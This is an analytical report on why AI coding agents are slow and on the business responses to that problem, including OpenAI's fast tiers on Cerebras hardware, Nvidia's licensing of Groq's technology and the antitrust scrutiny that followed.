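A coding agent is a program that connects a language model to other programs, called tools, so that the model can carry out a task in steps. Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, an engineering post from OpenAI, describe how Codex fixes a bug. The process runs roughly like this:

1. Codex sends the user's request to the model.
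2. The model replies with a command, for example to search the code for relevant files.
3. Codex runs the command on the user's computer and sends back the result.
4. The model reads the result and replies with another command, such as opening a file, editing it or running the tests.
5. If a test fails, the model reads the error and tries again. Otherwise it writes a final message and the loop ends.

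One bug fix can take dozens of these rounds. The model can't choose its next command until it has the result of the last one, so the delays add up.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used Codex and Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, between September 2025 and June 2026. The average request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool uses. The median request needed only one further call after the first, but one in ten needed 20 or more. In a typical call, the model had about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, received 875 new tokens and wrote 214.

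Much of that writing is not for the user. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran Claude Code with two open models, Gemma and Qwen. With reasoning switched off, tool commands made up 70% to 98% of the tokens the models wrote. With reasoning switched on, it made up 29% to 68% of the tokens. Generating such text faster than a person can read is still useful.

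Reuters' sources also complained about speed in "AI communicating with other software", which follows the same loop with different tools. An agent that handles a customer's complaint might look up an order in one database, check the refund rules in another and then issue the refund. How much a faster chip would help depends on how quickly the other software responds. *SPORK* (2026) found that agents spent 16% of their time waiting for company databases, 19% for web searches and 37% for searching and browsing together. The database figure depends partly on the delay of at least two seconds that the experimenters simulated. In the browsing test, half the tool calls finished within about 1.2 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more, and a different AI chip would not have shortened those calls.

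### The parts of the wait

In each round, the request travels over the network to the provider, whose software checks and prepares it. The request may then queue until a machine is free. After prefill and decode, the tool runs, which can take minutes if it is a large set of tests.

Prefill is usually short, despite the long context, because the provider keeps the KV cache from the previous round. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7% of input tokens came from this cache. Most of the misses came after the user paused, presumably because the provider had deleted the cache to make room for others.

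OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), the announcement of its first coding model on Cerebras chips, gives a formula for the length of a task:

- task time = output tokens ÷ output speed + prefill tokens ÷ prefill speed + tool time + network overhead

The formula leaves out queueing, but it is good enough to estimate how much time faster output saves. Suppose a task needs 20,000 output tokens, and everything except decode takes 100 seconds. At 50 tokens per second, decode takes 400 seconds and the whole task takes 500.

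| Output speed (tokens/s) | Decode | Everything else | Whole task | Gain over the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 s | 100 s | 500 s | – |
| 125 | 160 s | 100 s | 260 s | 1.9 times as fast |
| 750 | 27 s | 100 s | 127 s | 3.9 times as fast |
| Unlimited | 0 s | 100 s | 100 s | 5 times as fast |

Output that is fifteen times as fast makes the task only about four times as fast, and no chip could make it more than five times as fast by speeding up decode alone. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If decode takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the whole task becomes

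- 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) times as fast

The other 100 seconds also matter more as decode time shrinks. Halving them cuts the task's total time by 10% at 50 tokens per second and by almost 40% at 750.

The example is a fairly big job. Requests in Zhu and colleagues' records average about 4,800 output tokens, a quarter as many as in the example.

### How much of the time goes to the model?

The published estimates seem to contradict one another. *JS$^2$* (2026) reported that the model took 99.87% of the time on short Python exercises, and Yuan and colleagues reported between 71% and 98% on their five benchmarks. But *AgentCgroup* (2026) put the model's share at 40% to 45% for coding tasks, and Zhu and colleagues put it at 41% in real use. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) concluded from ten applications that tools and other software took most of the time.

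The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. *AgentCgroup* included the time to start the agent and the isolated environment it worked in, which was 31% to 48% of the total. A programmer who already has Codex open doesn't wait for most of that. Without start-up, tools took an average of 20% of the time with one model and 35% with another, and the models took most of the rest. The tasks matter too, since a large project's tests take much longer to run than a short Python exercise.

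In data from real use collected by Zhu and colleagues, a few very slow tools dominate the total time developers spent waiting. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of all tool time. The median request took 38 seconds, and the median time per request was 29 seconds for the model and 0.3 seconds for tools. Developers therefore wait mainly for the model on a typical request, but on the longest requests they are more likely to be waiting for a program to finish.

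By a rough calculation, only about half of the model's time in a typical Codex call is spent writing tokens, a step called decode. From Codex logs, Zhu and colleagues estimated a median decode speed of 61 tokens per second, after a wait of about 3.1 seconds for the first token in each call. The median call wrote 184 tokens, which takes 3 seconds at that speed. The wait for the first token was some mixture of network delay, OpenAI's software, queueing and prefill, which the logs can't separate. Making decode fifteen times as fast would shorten such a call from 6.1 seconds to 3.3, less than doubling its overall speed.

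Yuan and colleagues found that decode took a much larger share of the model's time, 91% to 98.6%. They had two Nvidia H100s to themselves, kept the load low enough to avoid crowding, and had no delay from a commercial provider's checks or a long network route. Their result is therefore a better guide to what the chip does than the Codex logs, which better reflect what customers experienced.

A chip can also seem slow because it is handling too many requests at once. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents sharing their server from 15 to 25, each agent slowed from 30 tokens per second to 10 because the agents' caches no longer fitted in memory and the server kept recomputing them. *JS$^2$* likewise reports that queueing overtakes decode as the main delay when many requests arrive together. Some of Codex's slowness could therefore have come from OpenAI having too few GPUs for its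 users, which more Nvidia chips would have fixed. Neither Reuters' sources nor the Journal's account distinguished a shortage of chips from a limit on each chip's speed.

### OpenAI's own software caused part of the delay

Yu and Nathan write that running the model on GPUs used to be the slowest part of the Codex loop. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's main models of late 2025, produced about 65 tokens per second. The engineers' statement is the closest that OpenAI has come to confirming, under its employees' names, what the anonymous sources told Reuters. But their claim is narrower, because some part of any process has to be the slowest, and they do not write that the GPUs were slower than they should have been.

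A second source of delay was the software behind the Responses API, the interface through which Codex and other programs send requests to OpenAI's models. It took a noticeable time to handle each request, but this went unnoticed while inference was slow. When OpenAI prepared a model that would write over 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, the handling time became a large share of the wait.

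OpenAI's engineers started work on this around November 2025. They first reduced the work needed to handle each request. The servers kept text they had already converted into tokens, so they didn't have to convert it again. Requests skipped several intermediate services on their way to the machines running the model. The engineers also sped up some of the safety checks. Together these changes improved the time to first token by close to 45%.

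The larger problem was that the API treated every round of the loop as a new conversation. Codex sent the full history each time and the servers processed it again, which took longer as the conversation grew. The engineers replaced this with a WebSocket, a connection that stays open between rounds. The server now keeps the conversation, so Codex sends only what is new and some safety checks process only the new part. Billing and other bookkeeping for one round can run during the next.

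In February 2026, OpenAI reported the combined effect of these and related changes:

- 80% less overhead for each round trip between the user's computer and its servers
- 30% less overhead for each token
- 50% less time to the first token

The announcement also credits rewriting parts of the inference software and changing how sessions start. OpenAI turned on the new connection for Codex-Spark first and planned to extend it to all its models. According to Yu and Nathan, by April most of Codex's API traffic used it, and the work had made agents' loops up to 40% faster from start to finish.

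These figures show that some of the delay had nothing to do with Nvidia. They don't show how much, because OpenAI gave percentages without the original times in seconds. An 80% cut could have saved two seconds per round or a twentieth of a second. The 40% figure can't apply to every task. In the worked example at 50 tokens per second, a 40% cut would remove 200 seconds, but everything other than decode took only 100 seconds. Gains that large probably come from tasks with many short calls, or from models so fast that decode is no longer the main delay. Early results reported by InfoQ fit this explanation. Simple tasks ran about 15% faster, and complex multi-file jobs ran about 39% faster.

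### What customers pay for speed

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each selling at least one of their own models at different speeds. The table gives the prices per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, from OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

| Service | Input | Output | Multiple of the standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch (delayed bulk jobs) | $4.00 | $20 | 0.5 |
| Background, finished within 8 hours | $4.80 | $24 | 0.6 |
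| Background, finished within 2 hours | $5.60 | $28 | 0.7 |
| Standard | $8.00 | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $16.00 | $80 | 2 |

The Fast service is up to 2.5 times as fast as Standard, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*. OpenAI also sells Ultrafast, a faster, more expensive tier that it introduced on Cerebras chips. Anthropic charges the same prices for its best public model. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40 at normal speed, and $16 and $80 for a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast.

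Neither company names the chips behind its fast mode. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes its version as the same model in "a faster inference configuration" that mainly improves output speed, not the time to first token. Smaller batches on ordinary hardware could produce a gain of this size.

The premium for speed has fallen quickly. When Anthropic launched its first fast mode in February, it charged $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal price (Willison, 2026). By June, it was charging $50, twice the normal price, for a newer model with the same normal price. OpenAI followed a similar path in Codex, where OpenAI's *Speed* once offered 1.5 times the speed for 2 to 2.5 times the credits.

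Customers don't always get the advertised gain on a whole task. WorkOS, which sells login software to businesses, timed the same coding job under several of OpenAI's services, with four runs on each. The median run took 1,544 seconds at the API's standard speed and 1,052 seconds with the priority service, since renamed Fast, making it 1.47 times as fast for about twice the cost. The same job took 2,230 seconds in Codex at its standard speed. Four runs are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap between Codex and the API suggests that a user's speed also depends on how OpenAI divides its capacity among its products.

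The average request in Zhu and colleagues' records cost $1.01 at list prices and kept the model busy for 1.7 minutes. If a fast mode doubled the cost and made all of the model's work 2.5 times as fast, the developer would pay an extra dollar to save about a minute. That works out to about $60 an hour, comparable to what a programmer costs in a rich country, so it could be worth paying if the programmer would otherwise be waiting. Much of the extra money doesn't directly buy faster output, because OpenAI's Fast prices double the charge for rereading earlier context, which made up 60% of the cost in those records, as well as the charge for output tokens, which made up only 11%.

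SemiAnalysis' *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) takes the fast modes as proof that users will pay more for speed. Prices only show what companies offer, though, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many customers buy the fast modes. The drop from six times the standard price to twice could mean that fast service became cheaper to provide, or that too few people bought it at the original price. Still, both companies have brought fast modes to their newest models, so some customers probably use them. SemiAnalysis warns that the future split between ordinary and very fast service is difficult to estimate.

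Programming grew from 11% of AI queries at the start of 2025 to about 50% by the end of the year, according to an OpenRouter report cited by NVIDIA. OpenRouter sells developers access to many companies' models through one interface, so its customers write far more code than the average ChatGPT user. The figures show rapid growth among people who build software with AI, but they aren't a good measure of OpenAI's overall traffic.

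### Do faster answers make programmers more productive?

There is little direct evidence. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, found no consistent answer even to the broader question of whether coding assistants raise productivity. Results were often positive, but more so when researchers asked programmers for their impressions than when they measured the outcome.

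*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by the research group METR, used screen recordings of 44 programming tasks and found that developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI. One developer never waited more than about 20 seconds, and another used Twitter while waiting. Instant answers would therefore have saved at most about 4% of developers' time. The share may well be higher now, because today's agents work for longer stretches than the tools of early 2025 did.

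More recent records give a higher, though still modest, limit on how much time a faster model could save. When Zhu and colleagues capped each pause at an hour, developers' own reading, thinking and absence took up 64% of a session, tools 21% and the model 14.5%. A model that answered instantly would have shortened those sessions by about a seventh.

Adding up the minutes spent waiting may understate the harm, because waits can also break a programmer's concentration. The median wait in those records, 38 seconds, is too short to start other work but long enough for attention to wander. *EditFlow* (2026) cites research in which an interruption rate of just 10% nearly doubled the time needed to finish a task. That research covered interruptions in general, and a pause while an agent works may be less disruptive than a colleague's question. An engineer at the trading firm Jane Street told OpenAI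 that the Ultrafast tier let developers work "in a more focused and productive way", though OpenAI used the remark to promote the product in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). VentureBeat noted that faster answers seem to encourage programmers to experiment more, but that people still disagree about whether this leads to better software.

### Agents that work without supervision

Speed matters when somebody is waiting for the result, and this is less and less often the case. Anthropic advertises that Claude Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents. If a programmer starts a job in the evening and reads the result in the morning, it makes no difference whether the job took two hours or eight. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell faster modes, but Anthropic recommends the standard mode for long autonomous tasks, and OpenAI's *Fast mode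 FAQ* tells customers not to use Fast for large background jobs.

Coding agents can also finish work faster by running in parallel. Ten agents at 50 tokens per second together write as much as one agent at 500, and GPUs can run the ten slow agents far more cheaply than the one fast one. An operator with a thousand independent bugs to fix should prioritize total throughput, where Nvidia's chips are strongest, over the speed of each agent.

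A more capable model can save more time than a faster one. On a set of database tasks, Yuan and colleagues' Gemma model averaged 18 rounds with reasoning switched on and 109 with it off. Without reasoning, the model kept trying to edit files, and 95% of its 2,757 attempts failed. Reasoning adds tokens to each round, but here it removed five out of six rounds. OpenAI reported a similar effect for GPT-6 Astra on computer-use tasks. In a simulation of the delays, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed more of the work correctly.

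Parallel agents don't help, however, when each step depends on the one before. A thousand agents can fix separate bugs at once, but none of them can test a fix before it is written. Long jobs can also be urgent. OpenAI's engineers use the Ultrafast tier to find the cause of a failure while the system is still down. Its researchers used to start experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and OpenAI expects faster models to let them repeat that cycle several times a day.

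OpenAI told customers in February that Codex would eventually keep exchanging quick messages with the user while passing longer tasks to other agents in the background. Very fast chips would then handle the conversation, and much of the other work could stay on hardware that is slower for each user but cheaper per token.

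## What did OpenAI get from Cerebras?

OpenAI agreed to buy computing capacity from Cerebras that would draw 750 megawatts of electricity. By late 2026, the agreement had produced two services, both launched as previews with limited access: a small coding model that wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second and a fast tier for a much more capable model. The contract scheduled most of the hardware for 2027 and 2028.

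### The agreement

Companies give the size of such deals in megawatts because the electricity supply limits how many machines a data centre can run. OpenAI and Cerebras announced their deal on 14 January 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported that the companies would build the infrastructure in stages "through 2028" and that Cerebras would host it, so OpenAI doesn't have to house and cool the wafers itself. In their joint statement, the companies said the purpose was faster responses. They didn't give a price, but people familiar with the deal put it at more than $10 billion.

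According to the February Reuters story, Nvidia approached Cerebras about an acquisition, and Cerebras declined. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, later presented the OpenAI contract as a victory over Nvidia, saying of OpenAI's fast-inference business that "we took that from them," according to devtake's *Cerebras files for an IPO again*. Cerebras was preparing to go public, which gave Feldman a reason to describe it that way.

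In April, the reported value of the deal rose to more than $20 billion. Cerebras disclosed the higher figure and a $1 billion loan from OpenAI in its filing to go public, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Claw Times, a small news site relaying CNBC's reporting, described this as an expanded relationship and gave more of the terms.

| Term | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| Committed capacity | 750 megawatts, with 250 becoming available each year from 2026 to 2028 |
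| Option for OpenAI | A further 1,250 megawatts through 2030 |
| Value | More than $20 billion |
| Loan | $1 billion from OpenAI to Cerebras in January 2026, at 6% interest a year |
| Warrants | OpenAI may buy up to 33.4 million non-voting Cerebras shares, but gets the right to all of them only if it buys 2,000 megawatts |

The deal probably did not grow much in April. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 11 May, values the deal announced in January at more than $20 billion, and the commitment is still 750 megawatts. The warrants Cerebras issued in December 2025 require 2,000 megawatts, which is exactly the committed capacity plus the option, so the two companies probably had the larger figure in mind before they announced anything. The first estimate, "more than $10 billion", was low but not strictly wrong.

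A warrant is a right to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. Warrants that a supplier gives a customer work much like a discount, and Cerebras accounts for them that way, gradually deducting their value from revenue. OpenAI's warrants cover 33.4 million shares, more than the 30 million that Cerebras was offering to the public. In May, Cerebras expected to sell its shares for $150 to $160 each, which would make OpenAI's worth about $5 billion, less whatever OpenAI had to pay for them. At the contract's price per megawatt, 2,000 megawatts would cost about $53 billion, so the discount could approach a tenth.

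OpenAI is Cerebras's customer and lender, and possibly a future shareholder. Futurum's analysis of the filing, *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, describes the loan as working capital, while Claw Times reported that it was for building data centres. OpenAI was helping to pay for the capacity it intended to use. It also gains if Cerebras's share price rises, which is a reason for caution when either company praises the results.

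Under the agreement, OpenAI and Cerebras will also design future models together for future Cerebras hardware, according to the May filing. This could let the same number of wafers serve more users if the models are designed to have a smaller KV cache.

SemiAnalysis estimates that one megawatt of Cerebras systems can serve 256 simultaneous requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, the full 750-megawatt contract would let OpenAI serve about 190,000 requests at once, though its models may need more or less hardware than DeepSeek's. That would be a large service for programmers and businesses, but a small one for a company with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI is paying about $27 million per megawatt with hosting included, which is compatible with SemiAnalysis's figure of more than $20 million for the systems.

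### GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on 12 February 2026, ten days after the Reuters story. *Cerebras*, a company profile by the market research firm Sacra, calls the model the first milestone of the partnership. Spark generated more than 1,000 tokens per second and was reportedly about 15 times as fast as GPT-5.3-Codex, the full model that OpenAI ran on Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI offered Spark as a research preview to subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive plan for individuals.

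Spark was also worse at programming. OpenAI acknowledged that it did worse than the full model on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests changing the code of real software projects, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests completing jobs by typing commands into a computer.

Whether Spark's speed is worth the extra mistakes depends on how much time those mistakes take up. Suppose Spark saves four minutes on each task but fails at one more task in every five. It saves 20 minutes over five tasks, so a programmer loses time overall if noticing and repairing the extra failure takes longer than that. Spark would easily be the better choice for a small edit that the programmer can check at a glance, but an error that goes unnoticed until the software is in use could take far more than 20 minutes to deal with.

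Spark's speed is weak evidence of the chip's speed because OpenAI also changed the model. Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so it would be faster on any hardware. If Spark read a quarter as many weights as the full model, it could run up to four times as fast on the same GPU. If it did, the wafer and everything else would account for the rest of the 15-fold speedup, a factor of a little under four. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so the actual split is unknown.

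The reported speedup also compares a new service for a small group with one that OpenAI ran for all its Codex customers, presumably in much larger batches. Spark benefited from OpenAI's faster software as well. A fair test of the chip would compare it with GPUs running Spark with the same software and equally small batches.

### GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI previewed a second service on Cerebras hardware, a tier called Ultrafast. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, at up to 750 tokens per second, and was up to 14 times as fast as the Standard tier. OpenAI said that real-time speed had previously tended to require a smaller or more specialised model.

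*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), an article for Cerebras, reports the company's own tests. In one, Cerebras ran Sol in Codex at both speeds on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as writing legal briefs and building financial models. It found that Ultrafast finished the work 5.6 times as fast, with no loss of quality.

Amdahl's law predicts a gap like the one between 14 and 5.6 when some of the waiting doesn't depend on output speed. If Ultrafast really wrote 14 times as fast during this test, writing must have taken about 88% of the time at Standard speed. The other 12% went on prefill, tools, the network and anything else that Ultrafast left unchanged. On this estimate, even a chip that wrote instantly would have finished the tasks no more than about nine times as fast. Cerebras had an obvious interest in a good result, but its figure is more believable because it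 volunteered one so far below the 14 in its partner's headline.

The other test is harder to interpret. Cerebras tested Sol Ultrafast and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. Sol finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes and Fable in 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. But the two models ran in different coding tools and may have written different amounts for each answer. Er puts Sol's output speed at 11 times Fable's, yet Sol finished the exam only seven times as fast. The test fairly compares two products that a customer might choose between, but it can't isolate the effect of the wafer.

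OpenAI first offered Ultrafast for Sol to a small group of companies in fields such as commerce, financial research and customer support, and only through its API. *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, OpenAI's sign-up page for everyone else, warned that capacity was limited and that OpenAI would choose customers partly by how well their work suited the service, and asked applicants to describe their "latency pain".

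OpenAI published no price for Ultrafast during the preview, according to Appwrite, a company that sells tools to software developers. Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens on the Standard tier, and twice as much on Fast, the intermediate tier. At Standard prices, a single Ultrafast stream of 750 tokens per second would produce 2.7 million output tokens an hour and cost $81, compared with about $6 an hour at the Standard tier's speed. The customer would get about 14 times as much text per hour for the extra money, but an agent that went in the wrong direction would also waste money about 14 times as fast.

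### What "14 times faster" measures

Dividing 750 by 14 gives about 54 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard tier. This is an estimate, because OpenAI wrote "up to" before both numbers and the two maximums may not have occurred at the same time. But it is close to other figures for OpenAI's ordinary service.

| Service | Output speed (tokens/s) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, late 2025 | About 65 | Yu and Nathan, engineers at OpenAI |
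| Codex, September 2025 to June 2026 | 61 (median) | Estimate by Zhu and colleagues from users' logs |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | About 67 | Spark's 1,000 divided by 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | About 54 | Ultrafast's 750 divided by 14 |

The speed barely changed over these months, even though OpenAI was replacing its models and adding newer hardware. This suggests that OpenAI chose to keep Standard service at 50 to 70 tokens per second, well above reading speed, and used most of its improvements for other things, such as larger models or lower costs.

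Anthropic's ordinary speeds were similar. Er compared Sol Ultrafast with two Anthropic models, using measurements by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The ratios from that comparison imply about 68 tokens per second for Claude Fable 5 and 150 for the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic advertised that mode as up to 2.5 times as fast as normal, so Opus would ordinarily have run at about 60.

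OpenAI could exceed the Standard speed without Ultrafast. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offered the same GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the Standard speed, or about 134 tokens per second. OpenAI didn't name the hardware behind Fast mode. If it was GPUs, they could already run this model more than twice as fast as the comparison with Standard implies, and Cerebras was at most 5.6 times as fast as they were. That figure would still be for GPUs serving as many users as OpenAI found economical at double the price. A GPU system serving only one or a few users would probably have been faster.

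A customer who had been using the Standard tier would notice a 14-times improvement in speed. That figure is too high as an estimate of how much faster a wafer is than a GPU, but by an unknown amount.

### How much capacity had arrived by late 2026?

Cerebras's accounts suggest that OpenAI had received only a small part of what it ordered. Spread evenly over the three years from 2026 to 2028, $20 billion would come to nearly $1.7 billion a quarter. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Cerebras's adjusted revenue from all its customers was $230.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs that Cerebras passes on to customers, and payments would start low and rise as more machines came into use, but the difference is too large for these two factors to explain.

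Cerebras had $26 billion in unfilled orders at the end of that quarter, up from the $25 billion it had reported in August. Feldman told analysts that a significant portion came from OpenAI. He was also trying to make Cerebras less dependent on one buyer, and announced a contract with Microsoft that he expected to start producing revenue in early 2027. Sacra cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Cerebras's revenue will reach $8 billion in 2028, mainly because of OpenAI. That would be nearly nine times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

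Data centres are one constraint. The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results* reported that Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts of capacity running or under contract, all due by the end of 2027. According to Claw Times's schedule, OpenAI alone is entitled to 500 megawatts by then. Cerebras therefore has little room for delays if it is to supply its other customers too, which makes OpenAI's caution about access to Ultrafast understandable.

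### GPT-6 and the move of Ultrafast to Nvidia

OpenAI made Ultrafast much more widely available with its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, but ran that version on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia announced this on 1 October 2026, seven weeks after the Cerebras preview, in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). The company said the new service ran on Blackwell GPUs and generated tokens up to eight times as fast as Astra's Standard tier. All of Astra's API customers could use it, according to OpenAI's documentation, as could eligible users of Codex and ChatGPT Work.

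In August, "Ultrafast" meant a Cerebras system for a few selected companies. By October it also meant an Nvidia system open to every developer who used Astra through the API. The name therefore doesn't identify the hardware, and whether OpenAI's fastest tier runs on Cerebras depends on the model.

The Nvidia version was probably slower. If Astra's Standard speed was also about 50 tokens per second, eight times that would be 400, a little over half of what Sol reached on Cerebras. But Astra is a different model and may need more or less data for each token, so comparing the two multiples doesn't show which chip is faster. Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute, said the speed came partly from using OpenAI's own models to improve the inference software for Nvidia's GPUs. Harris's article is promotional, though Ruddarraju and a second OpenAI employee publicly endorsed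 its main point.

Feldman's remark about taking OpenAI's fast inference from Nvidia looks premature. Cerebras ran OpenAI's first very fast coding model and first very fast flagship, but Nvidia then supplied the service that more people could buy. It is unclear whether Cerebras ran any GPT-6 model. The contract commits OpenAI to far more Cerebras capacity than a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol could use, so OpenAI must either move newer models onto Cerebras chips or find many more customers for the models already there.

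Most subscribers used neither version of Ultrafast. According to a report from October 2026, their output speed rose from 30 to 50 tokens per second. The report called this "50% faster", but it is an increase of 67%. Rounding could explain the mismatch, since a rise from 33 to 50 is about 50%.

A starting speed of 30 to 33 tokens per second would also be well below the speeds in the table, which come partly from the API and from earlier models. This may be because subscribers were getting a slower service than developers who paid by the token. In WorkOS's timings, the same job took 44% longer in Codex than through the API at their standard speeds. If so, a rise to 45 or 50 tokens per second would have brought subscribers roughly level with what API customers already had, at about a fifteenth of the speed Sol reached on Cerebras.

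## How did Nvidia respond with Groq's technology?

Nvidia began addressing the speed of its hardware before Reuters reported OpenAI's complaint. On 24 December 2025, Nvidia announced that it would license inference technology from Groq, one of the startups OpenAI had been talking to, and hire many of Groq's employees. OpenAI and Cerebras announced a separate agreement three weeks later.

### The licence and OpenAI's talks with Groq

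A Reuters source said that Nvidia's deal "shut down" OpenAI's talks with Groq. It is unclear how far the talks had got. Cerebras issued OpenAI its warrants in December, so OpenAI was settling terms with Cerebras at about the same time. It may have wanted one supplier or both.

Nvidia's licence is non-exclusive, so Groq is still allowed to sell to OpenAI or license its designs to others. Groq remains a separate company with its own cloud service. But its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia. About 150 to 200 engineers went too, according to 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실*, a Korean news report. Barchart describes them as most of Groq's software engineers and hardware designers. A customer that signs contracts lasting several years, as OpenAI does, would want to know who would design the next chip, and after December most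 of those people worked for Nvidia. This makes the account of the talks plausible, though it still rests on one person.

Some reports value the deal at $20 billion and others at $17 billion. Court papers filed in October 2026 show that Nvidia paid a licence fee of about $17 billion and that the other $3 billion was Nvidia stock for Groq employees who joined it, according to 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of the case. Even the smaller sum is more than twice what Nvidia paid for its largest previous acquisition, the networking equipment maker Mellanox.

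### Why Nvidia wanted Groq

The deal looks defensive. Groq sold chips for the kind of work on which OpenAI reportedly found GPUs slow, and the deal reportedly ended Groq's talks with OpenAI, an important Nvidia customer. Nvidia had also approached Cerebras about an acquisition, according to Reuters, so it pursued both startups named in OpenAI's search. It also hired the people who would have designed Groq's next chips, which a licence alone didn't require.

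Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told employees in an email that the company planned to integrate Groq's low-latency processors into its own systems to serve more kinds of inference. In March 2026, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck told journalists that GPUs offer large memory and fast arithmetic, while LPUs are "optimized strictly for that extreme low-latency token generation", according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026).

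Nvidia's later decisions support this account. In September 2025, it had announced Rubin CPX, a chip to speed up prefill, for release by the end of 2026. By March 2026, it had put that chip on hold, and a spokesperson told CRN that Nvidia was concentrating on its Groq-based product and on decode. The Groq-based product reached full production in August, eight months after the deal. Nvidia would have had little reason to put its own chip on hold for Groq's if it had only wanted Groq out of the market.

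The purchase also marked a change in Nvidia's position on GPUs. In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is working on a top-secret AI inference chip* (2026), analyst Holger Mueller recalled Huang telling Nvidia's 2025 conference that the company's existing products would meet the growing demand for inference. Nine months after the conference, Nvidia made its largest deal ever to obtain a different kind of chip.

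Nvidia probably had both motives. Groq was a threat because its chips did something GPUs did poorly, so the same deal could fill a gap in Nvidia's range and take an alternative away from its customers. The finished product is good evidence that Nvidia wanted the technology, but it doesn't show whether Nvidia would have paid as much or hired as many people if Groq had not also been a possible supplier to OpenAI. It is also not known whether Nvidia knew about OpenAI's talks when it made its offer.

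### Senators, the Justice Department and Groq's former engineers

Large American companies normally have to notify the competition authorities before buying another company. They can avoid that review by licensing a company's technology and hiring many of its staff instead, which critics call a "reverse acqui-hire". In February 2026, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal complained about the practice to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, citing the Groq deal as one example.

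Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal then wrote to Huang on 19 March (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They argued that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name", because other companies would gain little from licensing designs that Groq no longer had the staff to improve. They also cited a federal rule that requires authorities to judge a deal by its substance if the parties structured it to avoid the notification law. The senators asked Huang to explain by 3 April why Nvidia hadn't simply bought Groq, what share of Groq's workforce it had hired and whether other companies could still license the LPU.

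OpenAI was the senators' main example of harm to competition. They pointed out that its talks with Groq had ended and that it had later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. That doesn't prove that the end of the talks led to the Nvidia deal, and OpenAI had found another supplier of fast chips in Cerebras. The better argument is that OpenAI lost the chance to have two such suppliers compete for its business.

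The Justice Department had probably begun its own investigation by then. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), published on 9 September, relayed a New York Times report based on two anonymous sources. They said the department had started examining soon after the December announcement whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information and could fine it, but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. An Nvidia spokesperson called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

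Two former Groq engineers, Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, sued over the deal in Delaware at the start of October. Both had left Groq before the deal but still owned shares. They say Groq's board gave shareholders no vote and did not properly try to get the best price. 권 lists Nvidia among the defendants, while Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* mentions only Groq's directors and a former officer.

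The engineers also object that Nvidia licensed Groq's technology instead of buying its shares. A share purchase would have paid the shareholders directly, whereas a licence fee is income for Groq, which owes tax on it first. At the federal rate of 21%, the tax on $17 billion could be as much as $3.6 billion, which might account for much of the "billions" the engineers say shareholders lost. They also say the price ignored how much more valuable the technology would become inside Nvidia. Groq says the suit has no merit and that the deal brought substantial value to its investors and employees.

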